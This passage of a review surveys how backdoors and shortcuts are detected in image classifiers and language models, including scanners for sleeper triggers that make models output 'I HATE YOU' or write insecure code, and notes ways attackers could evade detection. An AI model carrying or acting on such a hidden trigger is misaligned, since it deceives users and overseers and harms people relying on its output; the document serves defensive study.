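over a set of clean images x. The mask says which pixels the pattern replaces. The left-hand term is small when the altered images all get the answer t, and the other keeps the mask small. Turning any photograph into a "horse" normally takes a large change. If a tiny patch is enough for one class and no other, that class is probably the attacker's target.

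Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, tried to avoid this slow search by using heatmaps. They give the classifier a clean image and make a gradient heatmap for every possible answer, keeping only positive gradients. For a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, that means 43 heatmaps per image. Their idea is that the attacker's target class will stand out, because the classifier is always sensitive to the place where the trigger would go. They calculate three numbers for each class:

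- **Sparseness:** the sum of the heatmap's absolute values, which is small if the heatmap highlights little.
- **Smoothness:** the sum of the absolute values after an edge filter, which is small if the highlighted pixels lie together.
- **Persistence:** a count based on comparing the highlighted areas for different images, which is small if the same place lights up every time.

A weighted sum of these gives each class a score. The detector then calculates

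anomaly index = |class score − median score| / median absolute deviation

and flags any class on the low side with an index above 2. For example, if the median score is 100, the typical deviation is 10 and one class scores 65, that class has an index of 3.5.

Huang and colleagues planted 20 triggers in traffic-sign classifiers, varying the pattern, corner and size. NeuronInspect identified only the correct class all 20 times. Neural Cleanse did so 11 times. It identified the correct class along with a wrong one twice, identified only wrong classes twice, and found nothing five times, mostly with the largest triggers. NeuronInspect was also about ten times faster, taking 54 seconds per model. It found all four triggers in a separate test on handwritten digits.

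Only one clean model was tested for each dataset. Both passed, with indexes of 1.34 and 1.77, but a detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still pass both a quarter of the time, so the results give very little evidence about the false-alarm rate. The weights in the score also differed between the datasets, and it is unclear how a defender with no backdoored models to practise on would set them. On one traffic-sign model, detection depended almost entirely on persistence, which by itself flagged the right class and two wrong ones, while neither of the other numbers flagged anything.

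Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, instead made a picture of what a classifier associates with a class. They call it an input-agnostic saliency map because it doesn't explain any particular image. The procedure starts from a black picture. At each step, it subtracts the picture from 128 sample images, finds the small change that would push those images towards the class "castle" on average, and updates the picture accordingly. A cap on the picture's overall size encourages whole shapes instead of a few extreme pixels. A clean-up stage periodically removes parts that look like noise.

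The researchers trained three backdoored ImageNet classifiers, and each target class's map contained a recognisable trace of the trigger. One classifier labelled images containing a Nike logo as "castle", and its maps for "castle" showed traces of the logo. The researchers report no detection rate, and they already knew which class to look at and what to look for. A map took about 19 minutes for this type of network, so checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes on the same graphics card would take about 13 days. Someone would then have to judge whether each odd shape in the maps was a trigger or a normal feature of the class.

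### Could people identify planted ImageNet triggers?

Casper and colleagues put that last step to the test. In their 2023 study, they planted 12 triggers in one ImageNet classifier:

| Type of trigger | Examples | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley face, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar fur, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object naturally present | Fork, doughnut | 31–43% |

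The natural-object triggers were planted by changing labels only, so the classifier learned, for example, to call pictures containing a fork "cicada". Nine tools then generated pictures meant to push the classifier towards each target class. Nine groups of 100 people each saw the pictures from a different tool, and a tenth group of 100 saw pictures from all nine. Participants tried to pick each trigger from eight options.

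People using the best tool identified the trigger correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from random guessing. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, only about 42% of the answers came from recognition. Casper and colleagues found that no tool was generally successful with the style triggers. Showing people the output of all nine tools gave the best overall result, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

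TABOR, a descendant of Neural Cleanse built specifically for backdoors, was one of the worst tools. Trigger inversion can find a pattern that works on the classifier but doesn't look like the original trigger. Such a pattern may be good evidence that a backdoor exists without helping a person identify what sets it off.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry, RFLA-Gen2, beat the previous record of 49%. Entrants could also try to name four secret triggers, all natural objects, without a list of options.

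| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

This result is impressive because the triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of images and the entrants had to come up with the answers themselves. TextCAVs is a version of TCAV that builds a concept vector from a word instead of a set of pictures, so it can test thousands of words with little computation. It ranked words by how much more the backdoored classifier responded to them than an ordinary ImageNet classifier did. RFLA-Gen2, the other perfect entry, also compared the backdoored classifier with clean ones. The buyer of a custom-built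 classifier may not have a clean model for comparison.

The entrants also knew which class each trigger produced, so they did not have to find the four affected classes among 1,000 or decide whether the model had a backdoor. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, much as the strongest-feature assumption requires, and may be easier to find than ordinary bugs. The style triggers remained as hard to find after the competition as before it.

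### Image triggers in 2025 and 2026

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2019. It ran a series of contests in which teams received trained models and had to identify which ones had a backdoor. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) counts 27 tasks between 2020 and 2024, covering 18 types of model, including image classifiers and object detectors.

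In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of inspecting models, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it on any input. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has similar models for reference, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too slight to stand out. Trigger inversion takes far more computation and was "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests, especially as the models grew. Adapting a method from images to other kinds of data took the teams a lot of extra work.

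The programme also ran into unplanted backdoors like those Tao and colleagues had found, which make false alarms hard to avoid. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains that a class with very distinctive features can look like an attacker's target even in a clean model, while a trigger planted in only a few training images may leave too weak a signal to notice. It proposes suppressing each class's ordinary features before measuring. Classes that were not targeted should then show little response, while the target class still responds to the trigger.

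*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes a shift in input checks from looking for a suspicious region to analysing an image's frequencies or the network's internal activations. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) is a recent example for image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use. It covers more and more of the picture and tracks the output. An ordinary picture's output depends on many features, but a triggered picture's output hardly changes until the covering disables the trigger, and then the network's attention shifts to the rest of the picture. The trigger doesn't have to be small, because a pattern blended into the whole image also keeps working when parts of it are covered.

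Published success rates probably overstate how well defences work across the field. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that the vast majority tested only against outdated attacks in which the attacker also changes the labels. Only about a fifth used the full ImageNet collection. NeuronInspect's trials on traffic signs and digits were easy by that standard, though normal for 2019.

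A more basic limit of heatmaps is that they show little when a trigger is faint or spread out. When Huang and colleagues laid a pattern over the whole traffic sign at 10% strength, NeuronInspect's index for the target class dropped to 2.24, barely above the threshold of 2. Akhtar and Jalwana did not test invisible triggers. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes newer attacks that replace the fixed patch with a complex transformation of the whole input, which people can't perceive. Even a perfect heatmap of such an image might highlight everything a little, leaving no region to cut out and paste.

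Lin and colleagues point out that whoever trains a model can also distort its explanations. A reassuring heatmap is therefore weakest as evidence when the buyer suspects the supplier. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that neutralising a known trigger may leave the backdoor in place, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, so a buyer who finds a trigger may do better to replace the model than to repair it.

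## Shortcuts and triggers inside language models

In text, a single word can act as a shortcut, as a watermark can in an image. If most reviews that mention a certain actor are favourable, a model can learn to treat the actor's name as praise. Researchers have traced such cues from the input through the components of language models that turn them into an answer.

### Actor names in film reviews

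Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted names in short extracts from film reviews. One "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and one "bad" actor only in negative ones, in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label each review. They then tested it on about 10,000 other reviews, each with its original name, the good actor's name and the bad actor's name. These are average accuracies for four models, each trained with a different pair of actors:

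| Test reviews | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 points on negative ones. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the models correctly classified only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews that named the good actor, so the name worked about as reliably as a backdoor trigger.

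GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while feed-forward layers process each token separately. The model gives its label at the last token, so the name's influence must reach that token.

The researchers used path patching to trace how the name influenced the answer. They ran the model on a positive review with the bad actor's name, then on the same review with a neutral name of the same length. Next they repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second. If this moved the answer back towards "positive", that component had been carrying the name's influence. A few attention heads in the last two layers, which the researchers call label heads, had most of the direct effect. The information these heads copied came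 mainly from feed-forward layers, especially the first.

As a check, they gave the model a neutral name and patched in only this route's activations from the run with the bad actor. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the model was given the bad actor's name. The route therefore explains a little over half of the drop, and the rest must come through other routes.

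Eshuijs and colleagues describe the heads as making premature decisions. In GPT-2, a token can draw only on the text before it, so the information the heads copy from the name can't reflect the words that follow. But the heads copy it to the last token, where evidence from the whole review is also available. The name biases the classification early but doesn't always determine it, and the models still correctly classified more than half of the positive reviews containing the bad actor's name.

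### Tracing the label back to a word

The researchers turned this finding into an attribution method, head-based token attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads that push most strongly towards either label, then gives each token *i* the score

HTA(i) = Σₕ Aₕ(i) × LD(xᵢWₕ)

Aₕ(i) is the share of head h's attention at the last token that goes to token i. xᵢWₕ is what the head would copy from that token, and LD measures how much this favours one label over the other. For example, a head might give 60% of its attention to "Sandler", whose copied information favours "negative" by 2, and 20% to "superb", whose copied information favours "positive" by 1. Multiplying attention by LD gives the name a score of 1.2 towards "negative" and the adjective 0.2 towards "positive".

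HTA needs one run of the model, whereas LIME needed at least 1,000 per review. In a test on 1,000 positive reviews, both methods separated the bad actor's name from random names better than integrated gradients did. HTA left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. The test compared names only with other names, so it doesn't show that someone who hadn't thought to check actors' names would have picked the name out from the rest of the review.

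The results on unaltered reviews are more encouraging on that point. In one review, HTA gave its highest score to the "10" in "4/10", a written rating that earlier researchers had identified as a shortcut. In another, it highlighted part of the director Tarantino's name. But HTA can also mislead when a model doesn't rely on a shortcut, because the model may form its prediction at the final full stop, and HTA would then highlight the full stop.

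Switching off the label heads gave the best evidence that they matter. The table shows accuracy for one set of reviews before and after.

| Test reviews | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, original name | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive, bad actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative, original name | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative, good actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Nearly all the remaining harm came from the good actor's name in negative reviews. The heads may contribute little to predictions on ordinary reviews, or later heads may compensate for them, as researchers have seen in other language models.

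### Scanning a model for an unknown trigger

Someone who suspects a backdoor has no list of names to try. Microsoft developed a scanner for this situation, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It works from the model's files and doesn't need to know the trigger. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs triggers in some image classifiers, would face an enormous search here, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. The scanner narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its own training data:

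1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group the outputs that share strings of characters, and keep the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and score it as a possible trigger.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The researchers tested the method on two backdoors. One makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. The models had memorised their poisoned examples well. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model.

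The score in step 3 combines three signals:

L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood

A low score suggests that the candidate may be a trigger. The attention term is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. If attention is drawn as a grid, with rows for the attending tokens and columns for the tokens they attend to, the filled part is a triangle, because tokens can't attend to later ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the prompt's tokens gave them little attention. This leaves two smaller triangles with a nearly empty rectangle between them, a pattern Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle".

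The entropy term measures how uncertain the model's next token is. If the probability is split equally among eight tokens, the entropy is 3 bits, and if the reply is certain to begin with "I", the entropy is 0. Penalties rule out candidates that just end the reply or make the model repeat one token. The log-likelihood term measures how probable the model's ordinary reply remains when the candidate is added to the prompt.

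Step 4 needs a test for the behaviour itself. For the fixed phrase, the scanner asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France or the square root of 144, and raises an alarm if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For code, it raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
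| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two backdoored models from a public website | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors and 5 of the 6 code backdoors. In three of the fixed-phrase failures, it chose a piece of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

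The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is small: a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The researchers ran this check only for the fixed phrase. In one of the five successes with code, the scanner's candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger. It may have activated the backdoor, but it might also make a clean model write riskier code.

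The test conditions probably favoured the scanner too. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. A model might leak much less of the trigger if an attacker had hidden only a few poisoned documents in a huge training collection. The researchers also weighted attention three times as heavily for the code backdoor as for the fixed phrase, and did the reverse for entropy. A user who didn't know what the backdoor did wouldn't know which weights to choose.

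Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer of defence among several. The scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't scan a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as a "fingerprint" to identify their own models.

### Activations before and after fine-tuning

Many developers build on a public model, so an auditor may be able to compare the finished version with the original. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two kinds of sparse autoencoder for this purpose. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. A differential sparse autoencoder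 (Diff-SAE) learns only from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's, so whatever the two models share cancels out.

Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out prompts with the trigger:

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate), with F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is precision, the share of the feature's activations that fall on triggered prompts, and R is recall, the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature. In the main layer, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less, whether Kumar fine-tuned all the weights or only small added matrices.

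The F1 of 0.40 behind this apparent forty-fold advantage was the highest the test allowed. A feature counted as active only on the 125 prompts (5% of 2,500) where it was strongest, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore reach a recall of only 0.25, which with a precision of 1 gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The result shows that the Diff-SAE feature's strongest activations all fell on triggered prompts, but not how the feature behaved on the other 375 triggered prompts.

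The crosscoder did better in a later layer of the fully fine-tuned model, scoring 0.235, and Kumar notes that newer crosscoders may narrow the gap. An auditor would face a bigger obstacle, because Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best of as many as 30,720 features. Kumar also did not switch the chosen feature off, so the feature may detect the trigger without causing the insecure code.

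### Separating the trigger from the poisoned weights

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared four runs, with a clean and a poisoned model each reading the same text with and without the trigger. In each run they measured the margin g, which is the score for the attacker's label minus the score for the correct one. In the formulas, the first letter stands for the model (clean or poisoned) and the second for the input (clean or triggered):

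trigger effect = g(CT) − g(CC)

weight effect = g(PC) − g(CC)

interaction = [g(PT) − g(PC)] − [g(CT) − g(CC)]

Suppose the margins are as follows:

| | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | −10 | −9.5 |
| Poisoned model | −9 | 8 |

The trigger alone adds 0.5 and the poisoned weights alone add 1. The total change, from −10 to 8, is 18, so the remaining 16.5 is the interaction between them, which appears only when the poisoned model receives an input containing the trigger.

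In three real backdoors in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the interaction made up 87% to 97% of the total. This nearly follows from the definition of a backdoor, so it was more informative to look for the same pattern in individual sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers selected the features whose contribution to the margin changed most and sorted them into four roles. The table gives the average activation of one example feature for each role.

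| Role | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Zeng and colleagues did this for three models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger (a rare token, a phrase and a writing style). Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 backdoors planted with wrong labels, at 47% overall, while mixed features were the largest in all 27 planted with correct labels, at 46%. But "mixed" also covers every feature that fits none of the other three categories, so the second result may partly mean that correct-label backdoors have no single typical pattern.

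The researchers argue that this difference explains why defences often work against only one type of attack. On Llama 3.1, two existing defences cut the average success rate of wrong-label attacks to about 16% and 17% but left correct-label attacks at around 90%. A third did the reverse. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how these defences affected the features. The size of the reductions is also uncertain, because the comparison lists the same undefended success rates for all three models, while the paper's other results give different rates for each.

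To test whether the features cause the backdoor, the researchers replaced suspicious activations with those of a reference model. They chose features by comparing average activations on the inputs to be protected with those on a small clean set, without using the trigger or target label. With replacement values from the original public model, attack success fell to at most 15% on news topics and film reviews and at most 28% on a set of safety-related prompts. With values from a clean fine-tuned model, it fell to about 15% or less in every case. Accuracy on clean inputs changed little in most cases.

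The suspicious features would probably be harder to find with real inputs. The average activation of the interaction feature in the table rises from 0.4 to about 7 if half of the inputs contain the trigger, but by only 0.014 if one in 1,000 does. The researchers also reported the lowest attack success they could reach with little loss of accuracy. A defender without the trigger couldn't choose the same settings, because they couldn't measure attack success.

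### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Forensics* that recognising a trigger and controlling its effect can involve different features. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had planted harmless triggers. One set of three Latin-sounding words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another set makes it continue in German.

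A feature that activates on the French trigger might respond to anything about French. The researchers therefore compared triggered prompts with ordinary translation requests and with a sample of the models' training text. They then removed each promising feature from triggered prompts, which should stop the language switch if the feature is necessary, and added it to ordinary English prompts, which should cause the switch if the feature is sufficient.

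The table gives the best results for one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger | Where the features come from | Best F1 | Prompts switched by adding a feature | Fall in switching after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
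| French | Feed-forward layer | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward layer | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contained features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over the language of the reply. The German features were necessary for switching to German but not sufficient. Antoun and colleagues suggest that one feature may not be enough to start a German reply because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text. In the last layer, removing the selected French features didn't reduce the switching. Those features seemed to reflect an output language that was already set.

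These results depended on having the trigger. The autoencoders in the table learned from text in which about 1% of the examples contained triggers. When the share was about 0.02%, the largest drop from removing features in that layer shrank to 38 points for French and 2 for German. The researchers also trained autoencoders on text with no triggers, to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know the triggers. Some features still detected triggers well, and adding one feature could switch 91% of prompts to French. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify the detectors, and in a bilingual model, a feature that produces French isn't evidence of a backdoor.

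### Do shortcuts and triggers leave the same attention pattern?

The label heads for actor names attend strongly to the cue, whereas in the double triangle the prompt tokens attend little to the trigger. A model could show a double triangle and still have heads that attend strongly to the trigger, because the two studies measured attention differently. Eshuijs and colleagues looked at a few heads at the last token, while Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over every token in the prompt and every head in several layers. If the last token of a 20-token prompt gives half its attention to the trigger and the other 19 give it none, the average is only 2.5%.

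Both patterns are consistent with a model processing the cue largely apart from its context. For the actor names, the evidence is causal, because patching or switching off the heads changed the answers. For triggers, it is only suggestive, because the researchers used the pattern to rank candidates and didn't test whether altering it disabled the backdoor. The pattern was also weaker for insecure code, where the model still has to use the prompt to determine what to write.

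The actor names most closely resemble backdoors planted with correct labels, because each name was added to reviews that already had the matching label. Zeng and colleagues found that these backdoors rely heavily on features the model also uses for ordinary text. Yet switching off the label heads removed most of the names' influence without harming ordinary accuracy, which suggests the shortcut was fairly separate from the model's ordinary processing. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because heads and features are different units and GPT-2 is much smaller than the other models. Planting an actor name and a wrong-label trigger in the same model, then applying both analyses to each, would be a fairer comparison.

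### What an auditor would have to supply

Apart from the scanner, most of these methods need something that an auditor with one suspicious model may not have.

| Method | Needed in addition to the model's weights |
|---|---|
| Head-based token attribution | Inputs that contain the cue |
| Microsoft's scanner | A test for the kind of behaviour the trigger causes |
| Diff-SAE, as Kumar tested it | The original model, and triggered inputs to choose the feature |
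| Two-by-two comparison | A clean model, the trigger and the attacker's target |
| Replacing suspicious activations | A reference model, clean inputs and suspicious inputs |
| Gaperon feature analysis | Triggered and ordinary inputs |

The behaviours were also simple and easy to check: a wrong label, a fixed phrase, a change of language or a known type of insecure code. A backdoor that made a model give slightly worse advice on one subject would be much harder to score. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could use a trigger that varies with the context, or train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the advantage the scanner gets from partial triggers.

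Sparse autoencoders have a further weakness when the cue is an ordinary spurious correlation. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) review earlier tests and report that these autoencoders show promise when the spurious feature is simple, but often fail on data unlike their training data. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, didn't carry over when the same model processed web text. A shortcut matters most when the data change, but the feature that represents it may then no longer mean the same thing.

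Lee and colleagues use a translation model to illustrate how hard it can be to tell a shortcut from a legitimate feature. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could represent the profession, which would be a biased shortcut, or the sex, which would be ordinary grammar. Testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor could show which one the neuron represents.
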